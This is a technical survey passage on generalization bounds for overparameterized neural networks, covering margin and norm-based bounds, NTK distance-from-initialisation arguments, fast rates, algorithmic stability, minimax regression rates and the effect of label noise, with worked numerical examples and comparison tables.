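*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) gives a bound that compares each layer with a reference matrix, which can be zero or the starting weights. The bound also includes the product of the layers' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For a square hidden layer, the spectral norm is about 2 after division by $\sqrt m$, whatever the width, so the product grows with depth but not with width.

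*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states the bound with zero as the reference, and the remaining factor then grows like $m$ for square hidden layers. With the starting weights as the reference, the factor measures movement, but in a norm that sums the sizes of the neurons' changes instead of their squares. Lei and Xie (2026) point out in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* that this norm can exceed the Euclidean distance by a factor of $\sqrt m$. This happens when all the neurons move by similar amounts, as they roughly do in the kernel regime.

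The next table compares these bounds for the one-hidden-layer network with fixed output signs. It omits constants and logarithms, and takes $n=m=10{,}000$, $d=1{,}000$ and $B^2=10$.

| What the bound measures | Order | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | $\sqrt{md/n}$ | 32 |
| Whole norm (Neyshabur and colleagues; Golowich and colleagues) | $\sqrt{md/n}$ | 32 |
| Movement added up over neurons (Bartlett and colleagues) | $B\sqrt{m/n}$ | 3.2 |
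| Euclidean distance from initialisation, linearised model | $B/\sqrt n$ | 0.03 |

Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the squared norm of each trained layer grows by about $B^2$ if the network is homogeneous and its output starts at zero. The last row therefore depends on how much the norm grows, while the second row depends on the norm itself. In a hidden layer of width 1,000, the squared norm starts at about a million and increases by 10.

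### Distance bounds without linearisation

Can one bound the complexity by the distance without assuming that the network is almost linear? Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, did this with the Euclidean distance for smooth activations. Lei and Xie extended the approach to any activation with a bounded slope, including the ReLU. For a network $\sum_jv_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, they measure movement by the path norm

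$$\sum_j|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j(0)\| .$$

In the scaling used here, $|v_j|=1/\sqrt m$, so the path norm is at most $B$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If only one neuron moves, the path norm is at most $B/\sqrt m$. The proof groups the neurons by how far they have moved and treats each group separately, which introduces a factor that grows like $\sqrt{\log m}$.

Their bound has another term because they let the output weights range over a ball around zero. With standard Gaussian hidden weights and output weights of total length 1, this term equals $\sqrt{m/2n}$, so measuring even one layer by its whole norm is enough to make the bound grow with the width. They also prove a lower bound containing the same term up to a constant, so the function class really is that large. The term disappears if the output weights stay fixed, since the starting network is then a single function.

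Lei and Xie evaluated the bound with all its constants on networks trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens, using 13,007 images and widths from 64 to 262,144. It stayed below 1 at every width, and also did so for photographs of aeroplanes and cars at widths up to 131,072. None of the other bounds they computed stayed below 1 throughout. The networks' hidden weights started much smaller than standard Gaussians, which matters because with the scaling used above, the extra term alone would be about 3 at the largest width.

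Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues remove the bound's dependence on width by changing the network. They divide each neuron's incoming weight vector by its length, so every hidden layer has a Frobenius norm of exactly 1 after the division by $\sqrt m$. A bound on the whole norm then gives a complexity of order $\sqrt{L/n}$ at any width. The drawback is that random weights in such a network shrink the signal by a factor of about $\sqrt m$ at each hidden layer. Its starting outputs are therefore tiny, which is partly why the function class is small.

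### The bound for the squared loss

Under the squared loss, the distance from initialisation is about $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$. Twice the complexity of the corresponding ball is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y\;\operatorname{trace}K}}{n}.$$

Multiplying the kernel by a constant doesn't change this, because longer gradients mean that the weights need to move less. The network that Arora and colleagues studied has a kernel matrix with $\tfrac12$ on its diagonal, which gives their bound:

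$$\text{test loss}\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top K^{-1}y}{n}}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\lambda_0\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the infinite-width kernel matrix, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, has a slope of at most 1, and is zero when the output equals the label. The theorem requires small starting weights and a width polynomial in $n$, $1/\lambda_0$ and $1/\delta$. It also requires at least on the order of $\frac{1}{\eta\lambda_0}\log\frac n\delta$ training steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate when the training objective is summed over the examples rather than averaged. The second term accounts for the training loss, the rounding of the radius and the linearisation error.

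Two cases with $n=10{,}000$ and a unit diagonal show how much the labels matter. In the first, labels of $\pm1$ lie entirely along eigenvectors with eigenvalue $0.1n=1{,}000$. Their squared length is $n$, so

$$B^2=y^\top K^{-1}y=\frac{n}{0.1\,n}=10 .$$

The complexity is $\sqrt{10}/100\approx0.03$, and the main term of the guarantee is about 0.06. The assumption is demanding because the eigenvalues add up to $n$, so at most ten of them can be $0.1n$ or larger, and the labels must lie in a space of at most ten dimensions out of 10,000.

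In the second case, the labels are random coin flips, and the expected value of $B^2$ is $\operatorname{trace}(K^{-1})$, the sum of the $1/\lambda_j$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$n^2=\Bigl(\sum_j\sqrt{\lambda_j}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt{\lambda_j}}\Bigr)^2\le\sum_j\lambda_j\;\sum_j\frac1{\lambda_j}=n\,\operatorname{trace}(K^{-1}),$$

so $\operatorname{trace}(K^{-1})$ is at least $n$. It equals $n$ only if $K$ is the identity, which means that no two inputs are at all similar under the kernel. With $B^2=n$ the complexity bound is 1 and the main term of the guarantee is 2, which is vacuous for an error rate. Similar inputs make it worse. If the data consist of 5,000 nearly identical pairs like the one above, with no similarity between pairs, the expected $B^2$ is about 52,600 and the complexity bound about 2.3.

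The bound ought to be vacuous here, because every classifier has an expected test error of one half on random labels. The same formula gives a useful value for the first set of labels, with the same network and inputs, whereas a bound that depends only on the network would give the same value for both sets.

The guarantee is also sensitive to small eigenvalues. Suppose that 99 per cent of the squared label length lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1,000 and 1 per cent along eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.1. That 1 per cent adds 1,000 to $B^2$ and raises the main term from 0.06 to 0.64, which is worse than guessing. Stopping training early would leave most of that 1 per cent unfitted and keep $B$ small, but the training loss would be slightly higher.

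Arora and colleagues computed their measure for two classes of handwritten digits and two classes of small photographs, with 10,000 training images each. As they replaced more of the labels with random ones, in both the training and the test data, the measure rose in nearly the same way as the test error of a trained network of width 10,000.

### Deep networks

*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) extends this kind of bound to ReLU networks of any depth, with all layers trained under the logistic loss. The proof relies on stochastic gradient descent making a single pass over the data, with one new example at each step, rather than on Rademacher complexity. The weights before step $i$ don't depend on example $i$, so the loss on that example is an unbiased estimate of their test loss. The average of these losses therefore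 estimates the test loss of a network picked at random from the run. A wide network is almost linear near initialisation, so a comparison argument like the one for the logistic loss can bound this average.

For any radius $R$, the expected test error is at most four times the lowest average training loss of any linearised function within distance $R$ in each layer, plus a term of order $LR/\sqrt n$ and a confidence term. A larger $R$ lowers the training loss but increases the second term. The required width grows like $n^7$. Choosing $R$ just large enough to fit the data gives a bound of order

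$$L\sqrt{\frac{\tilde y^\top K^{-1}\tilde y}{n}}$$

up to logarithms. Here $\tilde y$ can be any vector of targets with $y_i\tilde y_i\ge1$, and not just the labels themselves. The smallest possible value of $\sqrt{\tilde y^\top K^{-1}\tilde y}$ is the shortest distance at which the linearised model gets every $y_if_i$ to at least 1. This is $1/\gamma$, the reciprocal of the NTK margin, so the bound is of order $L/(\gamma\sqrt n)$.

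Cao and Gu call their result sharper than that of Arora and colleagues because training the output layer as well adds a second part to the kernel, which can only reduce $y^\top K^{-1}y$. This doesn't settle the comparison, because with two layers the addition also raises the diagonal of the kernel from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac32$ in Cao and Gu's scaling. $B$ would have to fall by a factor of at least $\sqrt3$ to offset the larger trace in the complexity of a ball. Their bound hides factors of this size in its constants.

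One can also insert the distance for the logistic loss, about $2\log(S_T)/\gamma$, directly into the complexity of the ball. Li and colleagues quote an earlier bound of this kind for deep ReLU networks, by Chen, Cao and colleagues. Apart from logarithms and factors of depth, it is the smaller of

$$\frac1{\gamma\sqrt n}+\frac1{m^{1/6}\gamma^{4/3}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sqrt m}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

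The first expression is the complexity of a ball of radius $1/\gamma$ plus its linearisation error. The second has no linearisation error but grows with the width. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the complexity term $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ is 0.1. Halving it takes four times as much data, unless a sharper argument improves on the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

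## Can the guarantee shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size?

The guarantee can shrink faster if some network close to initialisation fits the data almost perfectly. For two classes that the kernel separates with margin $\gamma$, the bound on the test loss can fall like $1/(n\gamma^2)$ instead of $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and a million examples, the bound is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, ignoring logarithms and constants. For regression with noisy labels, the best possible rate depends on how smooth the target function is.

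### Why a low loss helps

If we choose a classifier with error rate $p$ before seeing the data, its training error is an average of $n$ independent zeros and ones with variance $p(1-p)$, so it typically differs from $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $n=10{,}000$, this difference is 0.005 for $p=\frac12$ and 0.0001 for $p=0.0001$. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the 10,000 examples, its error rate is below 0.0005 with 99 per cent confidence, whereas a bound that ignores the variance gives a limit of about 0.015.

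The bound from the previous section does not depend on the actual variance either. Its confidence term uses the largest possible variance, and its complexity term multiplies the complexity of the ball by the steepest slope of the loss. A low loss limits both the variance and the slope. If the loss lies between 0 and $b$, its square is at most $b$ times the loss, so the variance is at most $b$ times the mean loss.

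The slope needs a smooth loss, which means that the slope changes at a rate of at most some constant $H$. For the logistic loss $H=\frac14$. Suppose a non-negative loss $\ell$ has slope $s$ at some output. Moving the output downhill by $|s|/H$ lowers the loss by at least $s^2/2H$, and the loss can't go below zero, so

$$|s|\le\sqrt{2H\ell}.$$

Where the loss is low, changing the outputs hardly changes it. Gradient descent returns a function with low loss, so only the low-loss part of the ball matters, and losses vary much less there than over the whole ball. Theorists call the complexity of this part the local complexity.

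Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Smoothness, Low Noise and Fast Rates*, turned this into a theorem. Leaving out logarithms and constants, it bounds the gap between test and training loss by

$$\sqrt{\text{training loss}}\left(\mathcal R_n+\sqrt{\frac bn}\right)+\mathcal R_n^2+\frac bn ,$$

where $\mathcal R_n$ is the largest Rademacher complexity of the class over samples of size $n$. For a ball of radius $B$, $\mathcal R_n$ is about $B/\sqrt n$. When the training loss is of order one, the first term dominates and the bound is the old one. When it falls below $B^2/n$, the bound becomes of order $(B^2+b)/n$, so the squared distance takes the place of the distance.

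The logarithms matter at ordinary sample sizes. With $B^2=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, $\mathcal R_n^2$ is 0.001, but the full theorem multiplies it by $H(\log n)^3$, which is about 195 for the logistic loss. This gives 0.2, compared with 0.06 from the plain argument. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, its squared term doesn't fall below the plain argument's value until $n$ is about a million.

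### Two limits on the movement

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Ji and Telgarsky bounded the test error by order $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt n)$, which is worse than the $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ given by a Euclidean ball. Their bound is worse because they measured how far each neuron moves, not the Euclidean distance moved by all the weights together. In the comparison argument for the logistic loss, the number $F$, of order $(\log n)^2/\gamma^2$ for separable data, bounds both the squared distance from the weights to the reference and the sum over steps of the learning rate $\eta$ times the loss. Each step moves a neuron by at most $\eta/\sqrt m$ times the loss, so no neuron moves further than $F/\sqrt m$ in total.

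Ji and Telgarsky built their function class from the limit on how far each neuron can move. If all $m$ neurons may move by $F/\sqrt m$, the total distance can reach $F$ rather than $\sqrt F$, and the complexity is of order $F/\sqrt n$. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* that using low loss to square this term only gives a bound of $1/(n\gamma^4)$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $n=10{,}000$, that bound is 1, which is vacuous.

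Lei and colleagues impose both limits at once. For each neuron $r$, they split the training inputs by whether $|w_r\cdot x_i|$ exceeds $F/\sqrt m$ at initialisation. If it does, the neuron can't switch on or off at $x_i$, so its contribution to the output is linear in the change of its weights. For these pairs of neurons and inputs, the usual calculation for a Euclidean ball gives a complexity of order $\sqrt{F/n}$.

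The remaining pairs, where the neuron might switch, are only a fraction of order $F/\sqrt m$ of the total. A cruder estimate, which treats the neurons one at a time, is enough for them:

$$\frac{F^{3/2}}{m^{1/4}\sqrt n}.$$

This is smaller than $\sqrt{F/n}$ once $m$ exceeds $F^4$, that is, $(\log n)^8/\gamma^8$, which is also the width that training requires. The earlier treatment added a linearisation error that did not depend on the number of examples. Here the random signs also average out the switching part, so that part keeps its factor of $1/\sqrt n$ and the width need not grow as a power of $n$.

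The resulting theorem covers the logistic loss, inputs of length 1 and paired initialisation. If training stops at $S_T=n$, the test loss averaged over all the steps is, with high probability, at most of order $1/(n\gamma^2)$, up to logarithms. The bound therefore applies to a network picked at random from the run, but not necessarily to the last one. Stopping earlier would leave a higher training loss, of order $F/S_T$. Stopping much later would increase $F$, because the reference's test loss is known only up to an error of order $1/n$, and $F$ includes that error multiplied by $S_T$.

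The separating direction must still spread over many neurons, but it need not spread as evenly as in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem. A single neuron's share of the direction's length can be of order $\gamma/m^{1/4}$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$. The required width is as unrealistic as before. For $\gamma=0.1$, $n=10{,}000$ and a learning rate of 1, the explicit condition requires about $10^{20}$ neurons.

The rate also depends on clean labels. Without separability, Lei and colleagues bound the test loss by a constant times the reference's test loss, plus the reference's squared distance from initialisation divided by $n$. If 5 per cent of labels are flipped at random, no network has a test loss below 0.2, so the bound cannot fall below 0.2 times that constant, however large $n$ becomes.

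Work by Shamir and by Schliserman and Koren had already shown that, for separable data, gradient methods can't beat $1/(n\gamma^2)$ by more than logarithmic factors. A small example shows why. It has 100 inputs whose gradients at initialisation are orthogonal and have length 1, and each input has a random label $y_i=\pm1$. The direction with component $0.1\,y_i$ along each gradient has length 1 and margin $\gamma=0.1$. Of these inputs, 99 occur with probability $1/n$ each. A sample of size $n$ misses any given one of the 99 about 37 per cent of the time, and then every learning method has to guess its label and is wrong half the time. The expected error rate is about $18/n$, compared with $1/(n\gamma^2)=100/n$.

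On the noisy 2-XOR distribution, where $1/\gamma$ is of order $d$, the theorem gives a rate of $d^2/n$. Li and colleagues trained one-hidden-layer networks on it for 500 steps and found a test error of about $0.15\,d^2/n$, both when they varied $n$ with $d$ fixed at 6 and when they varied $d$ with $n$ fixed at 64. This supports the rate only weakly, because for $d=6$ there are only 64 distinct inputs, and a random sample of 64 already includes about 63 per cent of them.

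### Where the sixth power of the depth comes from

For ReLU networks with $L$ trained layers, Li and colleagues proved a rate of

$$\frac{L^6}{n\gamma^2},$$

again up to logarithms, for the test loss averaged over a run with $S_T$ of order $n$. The function class is a Euclidean ball around the reference with squared radius $F$, and its complexity is of order $\sqrt{F/n}$ without any factor of $L$.

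The initialisation is part of the reason. Hu and colleagues' version of paired initialisation copies the whole network, but Li and colleagues pair the neurons only in the last trained layer. The two members of each pair then cancel in the gradients of all earlier layers, so those gradients start at exactly zero. Only the last trained layer therefore contributes to the kernel at initialisation, and so to the margin $\gamma$. In the kernel regime, a deep network initialised this way is a kernel method on top of random features that hardly change.

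The guarantee depends on the depth $L$ through $b$, the largest loss that any function in the class has on any possible input. With one hidden layer and inputs of length 1, moving the weights by a distance $D$ changes the output by at most $D$. For deep networks, earlier proofs multiplied the bound on this change by a constant at every layer, so the bound could be exponential in $L$. Li and colleagues reduced it to order $L^2D$.

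The proof places a fine grid of points on the input sphere and controls the network at each of them. The number of grid points is exponential in $dL$, but only its logarithm enters the required width. Between grid points, the old exponential estimate is good enough because the spacing is exponentially small.

The sixth power of $L$ then comes from two steps. An inequality for smooth losses squares the change in the output, so $b$ can be of order $L^4F$. The reference's largest loss, of order $L^2/\gamma$, contributes to $F$, so $F$ is of order $(1+\gamma L^2)/\gamma^2$. Rounding this up to $L^2/\gamma^2$ and substituting it for $F$ in $L^4F$ gives $L^6/\gamma^2$.

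Much of this factor looks avoidable. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, so the proof need not square the change in the output, and $b$ is at most of order $L^2/\gamma+L^2\sqrt F$. With this bound on $b$, the same proof gives $1/(n\gamma^2)$ without a depth factor when $\gamma$ is below $1/L^2$, and with a factor of at most order $L^3$ otherwise. With five layers and $\gamma=0.1$, the published bound improves on Chen, Cao and colleagues' slower rate of $L^{3/2}/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ only above about 200 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

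The test bound needs an extra factor of $n^3$ in the width because the linearisation error, of order $m^{-1/6}$, must fall below $1/\sqrt n$ to preserve the rate. Splitting the pairs into those that can and can't switch would avoid this, but the split doesn't carry over directly to deep networks. There, a neuron's input changes when earlier layers move, so the neuron's own movement doesn't determine whether it can switch. Li and colleagues leave open whether a width polylogarithmic in $n$ is enough.

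### Replacing one training example

Algorithmic stability gives the same rate without a function class. The argument compares two training runs of a network, the second with one example replaced by a fresh one. The expected gap between test and training loss equals the average change in loss on the replaced example from the first run to the second. If the two runs end with nearly the same weights, the gap is small.

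In the linearised model, the calculation takes a few lines. The loss is convex, so with a small learning rate, a gradient step on the shared examples never moves the two runs further apart. Only the replaced example can separate them. Its gradient carries a weight of $1/n$ and, under the logistic loss, is no longer than its loss if the gradients of the outputs have length at most 1. Averaged over which example is replaced, the expected distance between the runs is at most

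$$\frac2n\,\mathbb E\sum_{t<T}\eta_t\,\mathcal L(\theta_t)\;\le\;\frac{2F}{n}.$$

The slope of the loss is at most 1, so the expected gap is also at most $2F/n$, which is of order $(\log n)^2/(n\gamma^2)$. The squared distance to the reference therefore still determines the rate, through the sum of the losses during training.

A real network's loss isn't convex. Earlier stability proofs allowed for downward curvature of order $1/\sqrt m$, so each step could stretch the distance between the runs by a factor of $1+\eta/\sqrt m$. Over a whole run this gives $e^{S_T/\sqrt m}$, which stays bounded only if the width exceeds $S_T^2$. As Lei and colleagues explain, *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (Taheri and Thrampoulidis, 2024) showed that for smooth activations the downward curvature is at most of order $\mathcal L(\theta)/\sqrt m$, so it shrinks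 as the network fits the data. The factor for the whole run becomes $e^{F/\sqrt m}$, and a width of order $F^2$, or $(\log n)^4/\gamma^4$, keeps it bounded.

This argument needs second derivatives, so it excludes the ReLU. It also bounds only the expected test loss, and an expected loss of 0.01 allows a test loss of 1 for one training set in a hundred. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2025) extends the method to deep networks with smooth activations, but introduces a factor exponential in the depth.

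The table compares the results for data with NTK margin $\gamma$, without constants and logarithms.

| Source | Network | Bound on test loss or error | Depth factor in the bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | ReLU, one hidden layer | $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt n)$ | none | $1/\gamma^8$ |
| Chen, Cao and colleagues | ReLU, deep | $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, plus linearisation error | $L^{3/2}$ | $L^{22}/\gamma^8$ for training |
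| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | Smooth, one hidden layer | $1/(n\gamma^2)$, in expectation | none | $1/\gamma^4$ for training |
| Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar | Smooth, deep | $1/(n\gamma^2)$ | exponential in $L$ | $1/\gamma^{6L+4}$ |
| Lei and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | $1/(n\gamma^2)$ | none | $1/\gamma^8$ |
| Li and colleagues | ReLU, deep | $1/(n\gamma^2)$ | $L^6$ | $n^3d\,L^{16}/\gamma^8$ |

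### Regression and the detour through the kernel

With noisy labels, the loss can't approach zero without fitting the noise, so the arguments above don't apply. The natural measure here is the excess risk, which is the test loss minus that of the best possible predictor. Statisticians know how fast the excess risk of kernel gradient descent can fall, and a wide network achieves the same rate if its outputs stay close enough to those of the kernel method.

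Zhou and colleagues proved this for deep networks with smooth activations. Their proof goes from the trained network to its linearised model, then to gradient descent with the random finite-width kernel, and finally to gradient descent with the infinite-width kernel. The last step requires the most width. If two kernels differ by at most $\epsilon$ at every pair of inputs, the functions that gradient descent learns with them differ by at most order $S_T^2\,\epsilon$. The finite-width kernel differs from the infinite-width kernel by at most order $\sqrt{d/m}$. Substituting this for $\epsilon$ and squaring the bound gives the error of order $d\,S_T^4/m$ mentioned earlier.

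Earlier proofs for networks with one hidden layer used the finite-width kernel, so they had to show that its eigenvalues decay as fast as those of the infinite-width kernel. To do this, they relied on the finite-width kernel being a sum over independent neurons, which isn't true in a deep network. Using the infinite-width kernel directly avoids this step.

Two exponents determine the rate. The capacity $p$, between 0 and 1, describes the kernel, and a smaller $p$ means that its eigenvalues decay faster. The condition holds if the $i$-th eigenvalue falls at least as fast as $i^{-1/p}$, and $p=1$ is always allowed. The smoothness $r$ describes the target function, and at $r=\frac12$ the target has a finite RKHS norm. If $2r+p>1$, a deep network trained up to $S_T$ of order $n^{1/(2r+p)}$ has an excess risk of order

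$$n^{-2r/(2r+p)}.$$

This is the minimax rate, so no method can guarantee a faster one for all problems with these exponents. The table gives its value for $n=10{,}000$, along with the training time and the required width, again without constants and logarithms.

| $r$ | $p$ | Rate | Excess risk | $S_T$ | Width divided by $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | $n^{-0.5}$ | 0.01 | 100 | $10^{10}$ |
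| 0.5 | 0.5 | $n^{-0.67}$ | 0.002 | 460 | $2\times10^{13}$ |
| 2 | 1 | $n^{-0.8}$ | 0.0006 | 6 | $3\times10^6$ |
| 2 | 0.5 | $n^{-0.89}$ | 0.0003 | 8 | $10^7$ |

A smoother target lies mostly along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, so training can stop earlier and the network can be narrower. In high dimensions, the capacity $p$ barely improves the rate. For inputs spread evenly over the sphere, the eigenvalues of the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel fall like $i^{-d/(d-1)}$, so $p=(d-1)/d$. With $d=100$ and $r=\frac12$, the rate is $n^{-0.503}$, and only a much smoother target would improve it noticeably.

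The distance from initialisation matters less here than in the classification bounds. It only has to be small enough for the linearised model to hold, and a schedule bound of order $\sqrt{S_T}$ is enough for that. Zhou and colleagues also trained networks of width 64 to 512 on a simple function of five-dimensional inputs. The wider networks had outputs and test errors closer to those of kernel gradient descent.

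For deep ReLU networks, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, obtained the same rate with an approximation error of order

$$\frac{L^{14/3}\,S_T^4}{m^{1/3}} .$$

The dependence on depth is polynomial, whereas the bound for smooth activations contains a constant raised to the power $L$. But because of the cube root, the width in the first row of the table would have to be of order $n^{7.5}=10^{30}$, times $L^{14}$. Both papers pair the neurons only in the last trained layer, so their kernels leave out the earlier layers, as in Li and colleagues' theorem.

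Stochastic gradient descent reaches the same rate for both kinds of activation. With smooth activations it adds an error of order $\eta$, so the learning rate must shrink as the sample grows.

### Adding up gradients along the path

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, replace the fixed ball by a quantity measured during training. Let $\ell(\theta,z)$ be the loss on an example $z$, and define the loss path kernel

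$$K_T(z,z')=\int_0^T\langle\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_t,z),\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_t,z')\rangle\,dt .$$

Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives an exact formula for the loss on any example, including one outside the training set:

$$\ell(\theta_T,z)=\ell(\theta_0,z)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nK_T(z,z_i).$$

Apart from its starting value, the trained network's loss is thus a function in the RKHS of this kernel, with no assumption about width. Its squared norm is the integral of $\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2$ over the path, which under gradient flow equals the total drop in the training loss. Inserting the norm and the trace into the complexity of a kernel ball, and doubling it as before, gives a leading term of

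$$\frac2n\,\sqrt{\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L_T}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^T\|\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_t,z_i)\|^2dt} .$$

The kernel depends on the training set, so the class isn't fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues address this using stability. Replacing one example changes the weights by order $1/n$, so different samples produce similar kernels, and the class needs to contain only kernels close to the typical one. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is Lipschitz and smooth in the weights, which, strictly speaking, excludes the ReLU. For non-convex losses, their estimate of how far apart two runs can get grows exponentially with training time, but they use it only to narrow the class, not as the bound itself.

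They report that their bound recovers the known ones in the kernel regime. For the squared loss, one can check this directly. Suppose the kernel matrix has ones on its diagonal, the labels are $\pm1$ and the output starts at zero. The errors decay exponentially as before, and the sum of integrals tends to $\frac n2\,y^\top K^{-1}y$. The training loss drops by $\frac12$, and the whole expression becomes

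$$\frac2n\sqrt{\tfrac12}\,\sqrt{\tfrac n2\,y^\top K^{-1}y}=\sqrt{\frac{y^\top K^{-1}y}{n}} .$$

This bound has the same form as Arora and colleagues', so in the kernel regime the accumulated gradients again measure the distance from initialisation, and the rate is still $1/\sqrt n$. An advantage of the method is that it also applies to networks whose kernel changes during training. Chen and colleagues found that the bound tracked the actual gap between test and training loss for a standard 18-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

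## Do the norms stay small enough as the data grow?

When $K$ has ones on its diagonal, the main term of the guarantee is $2\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y/n}$. This term shrinks with more data only if $y^\top K^{-1}y$, the squared distance the weights move, grows more slowly than $n$. It does so for clean labels from a smooth enough function. If the labels are noisy and the network fits them exactly, $y^\top K^{-1}y$ grows at least in proportion to $n$, and the guarantee stops improving.

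### Noisy labels

Suppose each label contains independent noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The noise adds $s^2\operatorname{trace}(K^{-1})$ to the expected value of $y^\top K^{-1}y$, and this trace is at least $n$. So when the network fits every label exactly, the squared distance is at least about $s^2n$, and the complexity bound is at least about $s$ however large the sample.

If a fraction $p$ of labels of $\pm1$ are flipped at random, then $s^2=4p(1-p)$.

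| Labels flipped | Noise level $s$ | Main term, at least | Error of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.10 |

These values assume that no two inputs are similar under the kernel. With the 5,000 nearly identical pairs from earlier, flipping 5 per cent of the labels brings the main term to 2. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the eigenvalues of the ReLU kernel suggest that the squared distance grows like $n^{1+1/(d-1)}$, so the bound slowly worsens as data accumulate.

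For smoother kernels the growth can be much faster. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, proved that with a Gaussian kernel and noisy labels, any function that fits the training data by a fixed margin has an RKHS norm of at least

$$A\,e^{B\,n^{1/d}}$$

with high probability, where $A$ and $B$ are positive constants. The proof uses uniform convergence in reverse. Noise keeps the expected loss of every function above some positive constant, so a function with zero training loss has a gap at least that large. A ball of radius $R$ can contain such a function only if its complexity, measured by a quantity called the fat-shattering dimension, is at least proportional to $n$. For Gaussian kernels that dimension grows only like $(\log R)^d$, so $\log R$ must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$.

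The theorem covers Gaussian and similarly smooth kernels, but not the ReLU kernel. The exponential growth in the theorem also depends on a low dimension. With $d=50$, $n^{1/d}$ rises only from 1.15 to 1.32 as $n$ goes from a thousand to a million.

The experimental evidence is stronger. On synthetic data with 50-dimensional inputs and two well-separated classes, adding 1 per cent label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, yet the test error was only about 1 per cent, the best possible. Belkin and colleagues also found that kernel classifiers fitted to heavily corrupted labels still performed well, and did much better than chance with 80 per cent of the labels corrupted. A useful bound for such a classifier would have to lie between the noise level and the error of random guessing, so its constants could not be very loose.

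The sharper bound for low training loss doesn't meet this standard either. It squares the complexity, which gives $s^2$, or 0.04 when 1 per cent of the labels are flipped. That is the right order of magnitude, but for the squared loss and $n=10{,}000$ the theorem multiplies it by a logarithmic factor of about 780.

Early stopping restores the guarantee. By the formula for partly fitted labels, noise adds at most about $0.41\,s^2S_T$ to the expected squared distance in the linearised model. With $n=10{,}000$, 5 per cent of labels flipped and $S_T=100$, this is at most 8, compared with at least 1,900 at interpolation. If $S_T$ grows more slowly than $n$, the noise's contribution to the complexity tends to zero. Most of the noise then stays in the training loss, as it should, because fresh labels are noisy too.

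But early stopping doesn't explain why the interpolating classifiers do well. Belkin and colleagues found that it improved test error only slightly or not at all on six real data sets.

### The vanishing smallest eigenvalue

Many theorems in this field divide by the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix $K$. Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, showed that the eigenvalues of $K/n$ approach those of a fixed operator that depends only on the input distribution. This operator's eigenvalues tend to zero, so the smallest eigenvalue of $K/n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. The guaranteed speed of training, which is the rate $\lambda_0/n$ in the factor $e^{-\lambda_0t/n}$, also tends to zero.

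With a unit diagonal, this follows directly because the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ can't exceed the average eigenvalue, which is 1. In a fixed dimension, the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ itself also tends to zero. It is at most $1-K_{ij}$ for the closest pair of inputs. For the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel, scaled to a unit diagonal, this bound is about $\varphi/\pi$ when the angle $\varphi$ between the two inputs is small. For random points on a sphere in ten dimensions, the smallest angle is about 0.18 radians at $n=10{,}000$, which limits the eigenvalue to about 0.06. At a million points, the angle is about 0.06 radians and the limit is about 0.02. In a thousand dimensions, the eigenvalue would hardly fall over the same range.

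Su and Yang also point out that the test bound of Arora and colleagues need not shrink as the sample grows. If the labels lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, the main term is of order $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(K)}$. This objection seems weak because that eigenvector changes with the sample, so no fixed function of the input would generate such labels.

Their remedy is to let the target function determine the speed. Suppose the target lies in the eigenspaces of the operator with the largest eigenvalues, down to $\mu$, and let $\mu'$ be the next eigenvalue. For a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with paired initialisation and noiseless labels, with probability at least $1-3\delta$,

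$$\frac{\|f(t)-y\|}{\sqrt n}\le\left(1-\tfrac34\eta\mu\right)^t+\frac{16\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{(\mu-\mu')\sqrt n}$$

after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$. The speed no longer depends on $n$. A width of order $n\log n$ is enough if training stops after about $\log n$ steps, by which time the error is of order $1/\sqrt n$.
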